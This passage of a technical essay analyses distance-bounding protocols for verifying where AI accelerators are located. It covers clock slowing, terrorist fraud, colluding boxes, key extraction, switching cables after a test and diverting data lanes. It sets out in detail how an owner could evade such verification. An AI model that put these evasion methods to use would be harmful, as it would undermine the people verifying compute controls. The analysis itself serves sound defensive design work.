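| Timing chip at 80%, responding chip at 125% | 80 | 50 | 104 | 60 cm |

When both chips share the slowed clock, processing still takes 100 ticks because it slows along with the clock. The signal's speed doesn't change, so its 50 nanoseconds of travel count as only 40 ticks, and the distance appears to be 80% of its real value. This shortens the measured distance less than slowing only the timing chip does, but the fraud is harder to notice because the chips' timings agree and the processing delay matches the manufacturer's certificate. To make 7.5 m look like 3 m this way, the owner would have to run both chips at 40% of their normal speed.

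The obvious method for an owner with access to the board is to replace the reference. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) describes how a laser aimed at a quartz crystal can change its frequency without leaving a digital trace. *TimeTravel* (2024) presents an attack that uses sound waves to make a computer's real-time clock drift.

### Comparing clocks

Two chips with separate clocks can time each other. If only one clock is slow, the results will differ, and a suitable formula can also correct most of the error. Anliker and colleagues explain the method for radio ranging. Each device measures a round trip, *R*, and its own processing delay, *P*, and the one-way travel time is

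(*R*₁*R*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *P*₁ + *P*₂).

If the timing chip's clock runs at 80% speed and the responding chip's clock is correct, the timing chip counts 120 ticks for its round trip and the responding chip counts 175, because the slow chip takes 125 nanoseconds to answer. Both record 100 ticks for their own processing. The formula gives 22.2 nanoseconds, or 6.7 m, instead of the one-way method's 3 m. The formula can't correct errors in a clock that both chips share, and a dishonest responding chip can report any values.

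An attacker can shorten the measured distance by exploiting the correction for clock differences. In some radio ranging systems, the timing device estimates the other clock's speed from the frequency of the reply and corrects for it. Anliker and colleagues altered that frequency with about $1,400 of equipment, which made the other clock seem slow, so the timing device subtracted too much time for the reply delay. Two commercial chips 10 m apart then reported a distance of zero. The attack relied on a reply delay of 5 milliseconds, over which a clock error of a few parts per million changes the measured distance by metres. With a 5-nanosecond delay, the same kind of error would change it by a few hundredths of a millimetre at most.

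Comparing two clocks inside one chip can be very precise. In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) studied how protected programs can keep time on servers whose operators they do not trust. They counted how many times a processor core could add one to a number while the processor's timestamp counter advanced by 15 million ticks, about 5 milliseconds. After they removed two outliers from 10,000 runs, the count varied by about 5 parts per million, so a change to either clock alone would stand out. But if both clocks derive from one crystal, replacing the crystal changes both equally and the count stays the same.

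*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) uses a more independent comparison. It times a series of instructions that produce random numbers and stops the program if the time falls outside set limits. This assumes that the attacker can't control the speed of those instructions. The attacker in the paper controls the operating system, but an owner with physical access can also change the voltage and temperature.

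The protected counters in recent server processors have the same limitation. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's TDX detects attempts by the host software to shift the counter, and that AMD offers a similar feature. It is not obvious that either would detect a different crystal. A separate security module is no safer as a reference, because an attacker can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow.

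### Time from outside

A remote verifier can check the timing chip's clock over a long period, even though it can't time a nanosecond exchange over the internet. Suppose it sends two signed messages 100 seconds apart, and the chip immediately replies to each with a signed tick count. At 1 GHz the two counts should differ by 100 billion ticks, but a clock running at 80% speed would count only 80 billion. To hide this, the owner would have to delay the second message by 25 seconds, and the remote verifier would notice the late reply.

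Short checks are much less reliable. Triad, the system that Bettinger and colleagues analysed, calibrated its clocks over about a second. An attacker who selectively delayed messages from the outside time server could make a program's clock run fast or slow. In a one-second check, a delay of a quarter of a second would hide the clock running at 80% speed. *TriHaRd* first measures over a period such as 100 seconds, then makes only small corrections. If the remote verifier accepts up to 0.1 seconds of network delay, a 100-second check limits the hidden error to about 0.1%. Over a 10-nanosecond round trip, that error would shorten the measured distance by about 1.5 mm.

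Triad also let a single fast clock mislead the honest machines, because each machine adopted a later time from its peers. *TriHaRd* uses peers only as a check, and tolerates dishonest operators on just under half of the machines. Assuming an honest majority is reasonable for a cluster with several operators, but one owner can slow every clock in the building.

Satellite time is a poor substitute for the remote verifier's messages. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that someone with physical access can disconnect the antenna and feed a false signal into the receiver.

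However, none of these outside checks detects a short slowdown. A 49-round test takes about half a microsecond. If the owner slows the clock to 80% of its normal speed for one millisecond around the test, the count falls short by 0.2 milliseconds' worth of ticks, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary network delay. The owner can also run the clock slightly fast afterwards to make up the difference. The timing chip therefore needs another reference on the chip itself during the timed phase.

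### A second clock on the chip

A ring oscillator could provide that reference. It is a signal circulating through a loop of logic gates, so it needs no crystal that the owner could replace. However, *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes its frequency as proportional to the supply voltage. An owner could therefore slow the crystal and lower the voltage together so that the two clocks still agree. A voltage regulator and a temperature sensor on the chip would make that harder.

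Clock-tampering sensors have a similar gap. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes a small circuit that stores the normal length of a clock pulse and raises an alarm if the real pulses differ. The only way to bypass it is to change the speed of the gates and the clock by matching amounts. The paper describes this as harmless because the chip would still calculate correctly, but it would be harmful in a proximity test because the signal in the cable would not slow down with the gates and the clock.

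*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a method that checks software by timing a calculation and has the same problem. The method requires a dedicated controller or a physical jumper to hold the clock frequency fixed during the test, and the paper warns that a hidden circuit that disturbs the clock could defeat it. For accelerators, the crystal and the power regulators would have to sit inside the tamper-responding enclosure, or the owner could reach them without opening anything the remote verifier had sealed.

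The second clock does not have to be very accurate if the responding chip is fast. With a 10-nanosecond limit, an undetected slowdown of the timing chip to 80% of its normal speed lets the true round trip last 12.5 nanoseconds, which adds 37.5 cm to the allowed distance. With a limit of 2,196 nanoseconds, as for the NVLink measurement, the same slowdown would add 82 m. To pass the 10-nanosecond test with a responding chip 30 m away, the owner would have to slow the timing chip to about a twentieth of its normal speed, and even a ring oscillator with a 50% error would reveal that.

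## What happens when the distant chip helps a nearby accomplice?

Even a perfect clock shows only that something near the timing chip answered quickly. In terrorist fraud, a nearby accomplice gives that answer. The distant responding chip helps the accomplice pass without sharing its long-term key.

Avoine and colleagues recount in their framework that Adi Shamir called the Fiat-Shamir identification protocol secure even if someone ran it a million times in a Mafia-owned shop. Yvo Desmedt and his colleagues replied with two frauds. In mafia fraud, the shop owner relays the answers of an unsuspecting customer. In terrorist fraud, the person whose identity is used takes part willingly. The name comes from an example in which a terrorist arrives at a border with a device that looks like an electronic passport, and forwards the border computer's questions by radio to a sympathetic citizen, whose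 real passport answers them. The terrorist gets in under the citizen's name but can't do so again without the citizen's help.

A strict time limit defeats this version because the radio link adds delay. To meet the limit, the citizen's passport would have to supply the answers before the border computer sent the questions, which most distance-bounding protocols make easy.

### One session's answers

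In the eight-round example, the responding chip B held the registers 10011011 and 01110110. Suppose B is dishonest and 1,000 km away, with an accomplice next to the timing chip A. The accomplice forwards the nonces to B during setup. B calculates both registers and sends all 16 bits to the accomplice, who then waits for the challenges. When A sends 01001100, the accomplice picks the right bit from the right register for each challenge and returns 11010111, exactly as an honest B would. The accomplice always passes, and for a 49-round test B would need to send only 98 bits.

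In *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds*, Vaudenay explains why this does B no harm. Nobody can work back from the registers to the key, and the next session's nonces will produce new registers, so the accomplice's 98 bits are useless once the session ends.

The owner doesn't need a fast relay, because the distant chip sends the registers to the accomplice before the timed phase begins. A could shorten the pause after sending its nonce, but it has to leave an honest chip enough time to calculate the registers. If that takes a microsecond, a distant chip with much faster hardware could be up to 150 m away and still deliver them in time. A short pause might therefore keep the chip on the same site, but it can't ensure that the chip is in the same hall.

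Brands and Chaum's protocol has the same weakness. B gives the accomplice its secret bits in advance. The accomplice answers the challenges and reports them to B, which then signs the list. The signature is valid because it covers the real challenges. Bussard and Bagga (2004) note in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* that Brands and Chaum left this fraud as an open problem.

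Using quantum signals does not by itself prevent this attack. In a protocol from 2019, each challenge and each answer is a single quantum particle, and a device needs the correct settings to measure the challenge and prepare the answer. In *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, Bogner, Abidin and colleagues (2026) show that both chips derive these settings during setup, so a dishonest chip can send them to its accomplice, just as it can send the two registers. The accomplice then passes every round on a noise-free channel.

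### Making the help cost the key

Bussard and Bagga imagine a researcher whose mobile device opens the door to a confidential laboratory. The researcher is elsewhere while a friend stands at the door. They defend against this collusion by constructing the device's answers so that anyone who holds both complete sets can calculate the researcher's private key. The researcher can still help by handing over both sets, but the friend will then be able to open the door at any time.

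In a simple example, the shared key is the four bits 1011. The first register comes from the keyed hash as before, and the second is the exclusive-or of the first register and the key.

| Position | R⁰ | Key | R¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the challenges are 0110, an honest chip returns 0100. An eavesdropper sees only one of the two register bits at each position, and that bit is consistent with either value of the key bit. An accomplice needs both registers, 0110 and 1101, to be sure of passing, and their exclusive-or is the key, 1011.

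The distant chip gains little by holding back a few bits. With a 128-bit key and 128 rounds, if the chip supplies both bits in 88 positions and only one bit in the other 40, the accomplice passes with probability (3/4)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 99,000. The accomplice also learns 88 bits of the key, which leaves about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a single GPU to try them all.

Bussard and Bagga's protocol uses a private and a public key, so the timing chip never holds the secret, unlike in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

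1. The responding chip picks a random number *k* and calculates *e* = *ux* − *k*, where *x* is its private key and *u* is a number that it sends openly. It commits separately to every bit of *k* and *e*.
2. In each timed round, it returns a bit of *k* if the challenge is 0, or of *e* if the challenge is 1.
3. It opens the commitments to the bits it returned. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates knowledge of a secret without revealing it, that the committed numbers combine to give the private key belonging to its certified public key.

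Anyone with all of *k* and *e* can add them and recover *x*. The formula also gives a dishonest chip a way to cheat without an accomplice. Bussard and Bagga calculate that early answers succeed with probability (1/2)ⁿ, but this assumes that the bits of *k* and *e* are unrelated. The chip chooses both *u* and *k*, so it can pick an even *u* and set *k* to half of *ux*, which makes *e* equal to *k*. The protocol's arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, say 22 in a toy version. With *x* = 7 and *u* = 4, *ux* is 28, which wraps around to 6, so *k* and *e* are both 3. Each answer is then the same whatever the challenge, so the chip can send it early from any distance.

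*The Bussard-Bagga and Other Distance-Bounding Protocols under Attacks* presents attacks on the Bussard-Bagga protocol and some of its successors. According to the survey by Avoine and colleagues, one of these attacks recovers the key.

### Reid's protocol and the Swiss-Knife repair

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for a radio tag. In 2007, Jason Reid and colleagues applied Bussard and Bagga's idea to a shared key, which requires far less. In their survey, Avoine and colleagues put a relay's chance of success against this protocol at 3/4 per round, compared with 1/2 against Bussard and Bagga's.

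A more serious problem is that an outsider can extract the key from honest chips. Vaudenay describes the attack on the exclusive-or version. Suppose both chips in the four-bit example are genuine and sit side by side. The owner has put a small circuit into the cable that can invert one challenge. In the first test, it changes the first challenge from 0 to 1. The responding chip returns 1 from the second register, but the correct answer is 0, from the first, so the test fails. The failure shows the owner that the registers differ there, so the first key bit is 1. In another test, the circuit inverts the second challenge. Both registers hold a 1 there, so the test passes, and the owner learns that the second key bit is 0.

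Each test reveals one bit of the key, so 128 tests reveal a 128-bit key. The owner only needs access to the cable and a way to learn whether each test passed. The same attack reveals nothing lasting against Hancke and Kuhn's original protocol, because its registers depend on the key only through the hash.

The Swiss-Knife protocol, which Chong Hee Kim, Gildas Avoine and colleagues published in 2008, fixes this vulnerability with one more message. Before anyone learns the result, the responding chip sends a keyed hash of the whole exchange, including the challenges it received. An inverted challenge then makes the test fail whatever the key bit is, so the failure reveals nothing about the key bit. The extra message also reduces a relay's chance of success to 1/2 per round, as Brands and Chaum's final signature does.

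Published attacks recover the key from three related protocols: Reid's, one by Tu and Piramuthu, and Hitomi. Avoine and colleagues therefore leave them out of their comparison. Hitomi's designers had meant it to repair a weakness they saw in Swiss-Knife when nonces repeat.

Swiss-Knife has its own weakness if the timing chip tolerates errors. Vaudenay credits Gerhard Hancke with noticing that a dishonest chip can give its accomplice slightly damaged registers. Suppose a 128-round test allows 12 wrong answers. The distant chip flips 24 bits of its 128-bit key and prepares the second register with this false key. In each of those 24 positions, one of the two answers is wrong, so the accomplice makes 12 mistakes on average and passes 58% of the time. But the accomplice learns only a key with 24 errors in unknown positions, which leaves about 6 × 10²⁵ possible corrections.

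A short cable makes this attack much harder because errors are rare, so the test can be strict. If the timing chip allows only one wrong answer, the distant chip can flip two bits and its accomplice will still pass three times out of four. But the accomplice can then narrow the distant chip's key to only 8,128 possibilities.

The choice of key also matters, because wherever the key has a 0, the two registers agree and a distant chip can safely answer early. Vaudenay points out that an all-zero key would make distance fraud trivial, and that a user might keep asking for new credentials until one had few 1s. The manufacturer would therefore have to generate the keys, without letting the owner choose or reject them.

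### What may the accomplice gain?

Terrorist fraud is harder to demonstrate than an ordinary attack because researchers must both carry it out and show that the accomplice learned nothing useful. Vaudenay regards this as a central difficulty, since even a successful collusion does not prove a protocol insecure. More than a decade later, *Security evaluation of quantum distance-bounding protocols via semidefinite programming* (Bogner, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field still has no agreed definition of resistance to terrorist fraud. The paper's own calculations cover one round at a time, so they exclude terrorist fraud, which depends on whether the help can be reused in later sessions.

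Four groups have proposed the main definitions of this fraud. Avoine and colleagues describe it informally. Ulrich Dürholz and colleagues introduced a formal model called SimTF in 2011, and Marc Fischlin and Cristina Onete added GameTF and a stricter form of SimTF in 2013. Ioana Boureanu, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa and Serge Vaudenay proposed "collusion fraud", which Vaudenay later developed into a condition called soundness.

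| Definition | Help the distant chip may give | What the accomplice must gain for the protocol to count as resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Avoine and colleagues | Anything that improves the present attack | Some advantage in future attacks |
| Dürholz and colleagues (SimTF) | Messages outside the timed phase | Ability to pass alone later, at least as often as with help |
| Fischlin and Onete (GameTF) | Also messages during the timed phase, but no round trip within one round | A better chance later than the best relay attack |
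| Boureanu and colleagues (collusion fraud) | Help in several sessions | A set chance of success in a later attack |
| Vaudenay (soundness) | Help in several successful sessions | The complete long-term secret |

A protocol by Fischlin and Onete satisfies SimTF but not soundness. It has two secrets, *x* for the keyed hash and *y* for the difference between the registers. A chip normally needs both, but a special mode that honest chips never use lets a device pass without *x*. The device sends a guess at *y* and then echoes each challenge. The closer the guess is to *y*, the more likely the timing chip is to accept.

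An accomplice who has received good answers can work out something close to *y* and later use the special mode to pass without help. The protocol therefore counts as resistant under SimTF, because the distant chip can't limit its help to one session. It doesn't meet the soundness requirement, which is that an observer with the accomplice's records can reconstruct the whole secret, because *x* never leaks.

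The special mode weakens the protocol against relays, because a relay can use it with a random guess. Vaudenay calculates that when up to 10% of answers may be wrong, pushing a relay's chance of success below 2⁻⁸⁰ (about one in 10²⁴) takes 144 rounds without the special mode and 724 with it. He calls it "pretty weird" to include code that honest participants never run. A remote verifier would surely object to a proximity test that deliberately includes a way to pass without the full key.

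Fischlin and Onete also modified Swiss-Knife to use two secrets, *x* to drive the hash and *y* in the answers, because a proof of security is difficult when one key does both. They proved that the result met GameTF. Vaudenay then found a terrorist fraud that passes every time. The distant chip reveals *y* and the first register, and handles the untimed messages itself. The accomplice can fill in the second register, but without *x* it can't calculate the final message in a later session, so it has the same 1/2 chance per round as any relay. Vaudenay concludes that either the proof is wrong or GameTF doesn't capture the fraud properly.

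The SKI protocols, designed by Boureanu and colleagues, do satisfy soundness. They add a third challenge, whose answer combines both registers with a string derived from the key. But in each session that string depends on only one bit of information about the key, so an accomplice needs about 128 successful frauds to reconstruct a 128-bit key. With weekly tests, this would take two and a half years. The distant chip therefore gives away very little of its key in a single fraud, even though the protocol meets the strictest of the definitions.

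Speed was the main objection to SKI for cards and tags. Under the conditions above, SKI needs 353 rounds against relays, 724 against distance fraud and 2,388 against collusion. Between accelerators, 2,388 rounds at 10 nanoseconds each would take 24 microseconds, so the number of rounds is not a reason to reject it.

Avoine, Bultel and colleagues (2017), in *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol*, drop the requirement that the key leak. In their design, the distant party keeps its key, but the accomplice can reuse the information it received to pass later tests in the distant party's name. This should discourage the distant party from helping just as much as leaking its key would.

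### An owner who is its own accomplice

All of these defences rely on the distant party being unwilling to give the accomplice lasting access. Bussard and Bagga explicitly assume that the private key is so valuable that its holder would not reveal it to anyone. This is plausible for the researcher at the laboratory door, because the friend might return at night, sell the key, or do something for which the researcher would take the blame. A cardholder would have similar worries about a stranger who could keep making payments. The deterrent is weaker between spouses or close colleagues, who may already share their passwords.

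It can also fail when the key has no other use. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a person under home confinement who wears an electronic ankle bracelet. The wearer goes out while an accomplice stays near the monitoring equipment and answers for the bracelet. The wearer would have little reason to protect the bracelet's key from that accomplice, who could use it only to report that the wearer is at home, which the wearer wants every day.

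An owner of accelerators is in the same position. Suppose the owner moves 36 chips from a rack to another hall and leaves a box behind to answer for them. The owner built the box, controls the network around it and can destroy it before an inspection. If the protocol leaks all 36 keys to the box, the owner has only copied its own secrets from one of its machines to another. The leak also makes the fraud easier by turning terrorist fraud into emulation, since after the first tests the box can answer without contacting the distant chips.

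The formal definitions do not address this problem because they depend on what the accomplice gains. Bogner and colleagues define terrorist fraud to cover only "non-transferable" help, which leaves the accomplice with a negligible chance of passing a second test alone. This restriction makes sense for comparing protocols, since no protocol can distinguish a chip from a perfect copy that holds its key. But a remote verifier needs to know where the chip is, and its conclusion is equally wrong whether or not the accomplice has learned the key.

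Designing the registers to leak the long-term key could be harmful between accelerators. An owner might read the two registers from the fast responder beside the link pins without breaking into the secure processor that calculated them. With Reid's or Swiss-Knife's registers, a single reading would reveal the long-term key, whereas Hancke and Kuhn's original registers would reveal only the answers for one session, so the owner would have to repeat the theft for the next. The original registers therefore seem the better choice here, even though they offer no protection against terrorist fraud.

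The deterrent might still work if different parties controlled the chips and the building. A company that keeps its accelerators in a rival's data centre would hesitate to give the rival the chips' keys, particularly if the same keys protected its models or customers' data. Treaty designers could try to create a similar deterrent by attaching something valuable to each key. But an owner who kept the answering box under guard would only have to worry about an employee stealing the key, and a state could probably accept that risk.

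As another remedy, Bogner and colleagues suggest larger challenges, which would make a complete list of answers too long to send. This might work for a tag with a slow radio, but an owner of accelerators has plenty of bandwidth. With 20-bit challenges and one-bit answers, a list for 49 rounds is 6.4 megabytes, and a 400-gigabit link can deliver it in 0.13 milliseconds. Much longer challenges would make the list impossible to send, but the responding chip would then have to calculate each answer during the timed phase. If it used a temporary session key to do this, the distant chip could send the accomplice that key instead. Longer challenges would also bring back the early-answer tricks that single-bit rounds prevent.

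That leaves protection that works regardless of the owner's fears, such as hardware that prevents the owner from accessing the key or the registers. The framework by Avoine and colleagues shows that if the owner can neither observe nor alter what happens inside the responding chip, collusion is no more useful than relaying the chip's messages.

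## What if one owner controls both chips, the cables and the room?

An owner who can copy all the information a chip holds can defeat any timing test that uses ordinary messages. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no such test can verify a device's position if position is the device's only credential, because colluding devices can always pass as one device at a place where none of them is.

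### Two boxes and an empty slot

Suppose two trusted timing devices stand 20 m apart, and the owner claims that a chip sits halfway between them. Each timing device sends a challenge, timed so that both reach the midpoint at the same moment. The chip has to combine the two challenges in its answer and send that answer to both timing devices. A single device anywhere else would answer at least one of them too late.

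The owner leaves the midpoint empty and puts one box 3 m to its left and another 3 m to its right. Each box reads the challenge from its own side, sends a copy to the other box and calculates the answer as soon as it has both challenges. The times below assume that signals travel at the speed of light and that calculation is instant.

| Event | Time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| Each box receives the challenge from its own side | −10 |
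| The two challenges cross at the empty midpoint | 0 |
| Each box receives the other challenge and sends its answer | 10 |
| The boxes' answers reach the timing devices, 7 m away | 33.3 |
| A real chip's answers would arrive from 10 m away | 33.3 |

The boxes have both challenges 10 nanoseconds later than a real chip would, but each box is 10 nanoseconds closer to its timing device, so its reply still arrives on time. In the general proof, a box sits on the line between each timing device and the claimed position, and all the boxes are the same distance from that position. The attack never needs more boxes than there are timing devices. It works even if the encryption is unbreakable, because the boxes run the chip's own program.

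The result limits what several clocks can do. Three clocks around a rack can fix the position of a single accelerator, as Čapkun and Hubaux showed, but three boxes with the same secrets can each answer the nearest clock and fake a position between them. Hiding the clocks doesn't reliably prevent this, because Chandran and colleagues describe attacks that work when the owner learns whether each test succeeded.

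A test with one timing chip is even easier to fool, because a single box with copied secrets in the chip's place is enough.

### Limits on storage and on copying

The proof holds only if the owner can copy a chip's secrets, store the messages and forward perfect copies of them. The theorem may not apply to a protocol if one of these is impossible.

Chandran and colleagues propose sending more data than the owner can store. In their simplest protocol, one timing device broadcasts a very long random string, and the other sends a short key that determines which parts of the string the answer depends on. The string and the key arrive at the claimed position at the same time. A box closer to the source of the string receives the string before the key, so it would have to store nearly all of it.

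This assumption seems wrong between accelerators. In the example above, the left box would have to hold the string for only 20 nanoseconds until the key arrived. At 400 gigabits per second, 8,000 bits pass in that time, and a 4 m loop of fibre could hold them without any memory. The model excludes this by counting forwarded data towards the storage limit, but a real owner would not have to follow that rule. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues point out in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that the proofs also assume that the colluding devices cannot compute joint functions of their inputs.

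Quantum messages can't be copied perfectly. In a typical protocol, the chip receives a quantum particle from one side, and two ordinary challenges together determine how it must measure the particle. A box that measures before it has both challenges has to guess how to measure. If it waits for both, its answer to one side is late, and it can't give the other box a perfect copy of the particle.

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that colluding devices can also defeat every quantum protocol for verifying location if they share enough entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. Current protocols therefore try to make the attack impractical.

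Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues tested such a protocol with two stations 195 m apart (*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, 2026). Each test took two or four minutes and was designed to give cheaters at most a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of passing, provided they shared almost no entanglement beforehand. In September 2026, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues verified a device about 60 m away with commercial parts (*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, 2026). They needed 22 minutes of data, allowed cheaters a 1% chance of passing, and considered only attackers with limited resources who use the same strategy in every round. Lost photons used to be a major practical obstacle, but Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman have now proved that one protocol tolerates any amount of transmission loss against attackers with bounded entanglement (*Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant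 Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, 2026).

Even a perfect version of the test would not prove where an accelerator is. Kavuri and colleagues say that a successful test shows that someone performed a quantum measurement in the target region. The owner could move the accelerator and still pass by leaving the measuring equipment in the rack.

### An honest chip in dishonest hands

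The remaining exception is a key that cannot leave the chip. Chandran and colleagues mention unclonable, tamper-proof hardware as a defence against collusion, but do not rely on it because they want position to be the only credential. In 2018, Kılınç and Vaudenay based a model on such hardware in *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware*.

The model divides the responding side into a holder and a sealed device. The holder may forward, change or invent messages, recruit accomplices and take the device to another city. The sealed device always runs its program correctly, and the holder can neither alter the device nor read its secrets. The holder wins if the timing device accepts the sealed device's identity while the sealed device is far away. This condition covers mafia fraud, distance fraud, distance hijacking and terrorist fraud.

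In this model, a protocol resists terrorist fraud exactly when the sealed device, taken on its own, resists relays. The holder has no key, so it knows nothing that an outsider could not know. If the holder and an accomplice succeed in a terrorist fraud, the holder's equipment beside the distant device and the accomplice's equipment beside the timing device are the two ends of a relay, and the fraud is a mafia fraud against the sealed device. Conversely, a dishonest holder can carry out any relay attack that an outsider can.

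This would make cheating much harder for the owner who moved 36 accelerators to another hall. The box in the old rack could no longer obtain a list of answers in advance, so it would have to forward each challenge or guess. Forwarding a challenge 20 m and returning the answer adds at least 133 nanoseconds. A neighbouring chip's answers would be useless even with Brands and Chaum's unrepaired protocol, because a sealed chip would not sign answers that another chip gave.

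The owner also could not install a circuit that responds faster. In the earlier example of two chips 5 cm apart, this means the owner could hide only 1.6 m of distance instead of about 15 m. But the model assumes the device's speed is fixed, so it does not cover an owner who changes the chip's clock, voltage or temperature from outside.

Since the sealed device only has to resist relays, Kılınç and Vaudenay can use a very simple protocol.

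1. The two chips exchange nonces. Each feeds them and the shared key into a keyed function to produce *n* expected challenges and *n* answers.
2. In each round, the timing chip sends the next expected challenge.
3. The sealed chip returns the corresponding answer if the challenge is correct. If it is wrong, the chip ends the session.

Kılınç and Vaudenay put a relay's chance of success over n rounds at 3/2ⁿ⁺¹, plus negligible terms. This seems too low for more than one round. A relay can question the distant chip in advance, guessing each challenge until it gets one wrong, and then guess the answers for that round and any later ones. In a two-round test, it guesses both challenges correctly 1/4 of the time and passes. Another 1/4 of the time it gets only the first one right, and then has a 1/2 chance of guessing the missing answer. The other 1/2 of the time it gets the first one wrong, and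 then has a 1/4 chance of guessing both answers. Its total chance of passing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/2, while their formula gives 3/8.

For *n* rounds, the same reasoning gives (1/2)ⁿ × (1 + *n*/2), the same as for Avoine and Tchamkerten's tree of answers. Both protocols need 24 rounds to bring the chance below one in a million, but the sealed chip has to store only 48 bits here, compared with 4 megabytes for the tree.

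Another version suits chips that share no key. The timing chip chooses the challenges and answers, encrypts them with the sealed chip's public key and sends them during setup. Accelerators that can already prove their identity with certified keys could use a similar exchange.

*Implications of Position in Cryptography* (Kılınç Alper, 2018) extends the model from distance to position. A sealed device measures its distance to several base stations, calculates its position and signs the result. Chandran's theorem doesn't apply, because the owner can't make copies of the device to answer from several places at once.

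### What must hold inside the chip

Kılınç and Vaudenay stress that hiding the long-term key is necessary but not sufficient. An owner who could read the session's answers before the timed phase could still send them to an accomplice.

For two accelerators that belong to the same owner, the argument needs the following conditions:

- The long-term key exists only inside hardware that the owner cannot read, including any copy in the timing chip or the manufacturer's records.
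- The chip releases the answer for a round only after it receives a challenge for that round. It gives at most one answer per round and never reveals the rest of the list, even after an error or a reset.
- The chip contributes a new nonce to every session, as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.
- Every step that affects security happens inside the seal, from the key to the responder beside the link pins. The owner's software and equipment only carry messages.
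- The timing chip is also sealed and has a clock that the owner cannot slow down. Kılınç and Vaudenay assume that the timing device is always honest.

The chip doesn't have to identify who sent a challenge, because the number of rounds is already chosen to account for a relay that sends the chip challenges in advance.

Kılınç and Vaudenay concede that an attacker might break the tamper resistance with a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as power consumption. They still consider it more reasonable to assume strong hardware than to assume that a cheat will refuse to share a key. They note that protection against relays would survive if the tamper resistance failed. That protection helps an honest cardholder against an outside attacker, but it would not help a remote verifier if the owner broke the tamper resistance, because the owner would then be the attacker.

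### A copied key

If the owner extracts a chip's key, a small device can take the chip's place in the rack and answer for it. This breaks the assumption that the key stays inside the chip, so the remote verifier again faces copied secrets and colluding devices. Faster timing would not help, because the device is in fact beside the timing chip. It may even respond faster than the accelerator it replaces, since it only answers challenges.

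Attestation keys in commercial processors have not proved safe. Researchers extracted them from some Intel server platforms in 2025, as Sakurai describes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers an attack from September in which someone who controls the server breaks the systems that Intel and AMD sell to protect data from a server's operator.

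As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone extracting an attestation key from an AI accelerator. This is weak reassurance, since a state that had extracted one would have good reason to keep quiet. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) presents an attack that restores the full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory of the CMP 170HX, a restricted relative of Nvidia's A100. The attack shows that an owner can remove limits that a manufacturer built into such a chip, but it does not show that an owner can read the chip's key.

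One stolen key doesn't have to invalidate every test. In *distance bounding protocols*, Chothia, de Ruiter and Smyth define uncompromised distance bounding, a property for the case where the tested device is honest but other devices may not be. If a protocol has this property and each chip has its own key, an owner who wanted to move 360 chips secretly would have to extract 360 keys.

A timing chip's key is more valuable because the owner could use it to sign invented times for every neighbour the chip is supposed to test.

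### Recabling after the test

An owner who cannot extract any keys can still pass the test honestly and then change the wiring, which breaks the assumption that the chips and cables stay as they were between tests. A 49-round test lasts about half a microsecond, so one test a day covers about six trillionths of the day. A finer clock would locate the chips more precisely during that half microsecond, but it would not show where they were for the rest of the day.

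If the owner needs ten minutes to disconnect an accelerator tray and install it elsewhere, frequent tests at unpredictable times will probably detect that it is missing.

Changing a connection can be much faster. The owner can leave two genuine neighbours in place and put an electronic switch in the cable between them. The switch connects the neighbours during a test and connects each of them to a distant cluster the rest of the time. An extra 3 cm of cable would add 0.3 nanoseconds to the round trip, and a good switch might add less than a nanosecond, so the added delay could fit within the test's slack.

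To use the switch, the owner only needs to know when a test is coming. If the remote verifier requests each test over the internet, the owner can hold the request for a few milliseconds, change the connection and then deliver it, and the wait would look like ordinary network delay. To prevent this, the chips would have to choose the time of each test themselves and hide the setup messages among other encrypted data. The owner would then have very little warning, but might still guess from a pause in the normal traffic. Each change also interrupts the link, and a sealed chip could record the interruption.

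### When the data takes another route

The owner can defeat the test without switching anything if the timed bits and the training data can travel separately. Suppose chips A and B really are neighbours, their link has four lanes, and the test uses only one. The owner leaves that lane in place but connects the other three to chips in another hall. B still answers every challenge on time, using its own identity. The test correctly shows that A and B are close together, but it doesn't check where the other three quarters of the bandwidth goes.

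Ordinary servers have a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol meant to give a client an encrypted connection to a server with valid attestation. A client could check a legitimate server but then encrypt its data for a malicious one. None of the seven tested ways of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affects several products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

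Two accelerators could narrow the gap by deriving one session key inside their sealed parts and using it both for the timed answers and for encrypting the data on every lane. A chip in the other hall could then receive the diverted data but not read it.

But the owner's software also runs on B, and it needs the decrypted data to train a model. It can forward that data through any of B's other ports while B's sealed part keeps following the protocol. This breaks the assumption that data sent to the chip that answered will stay there.

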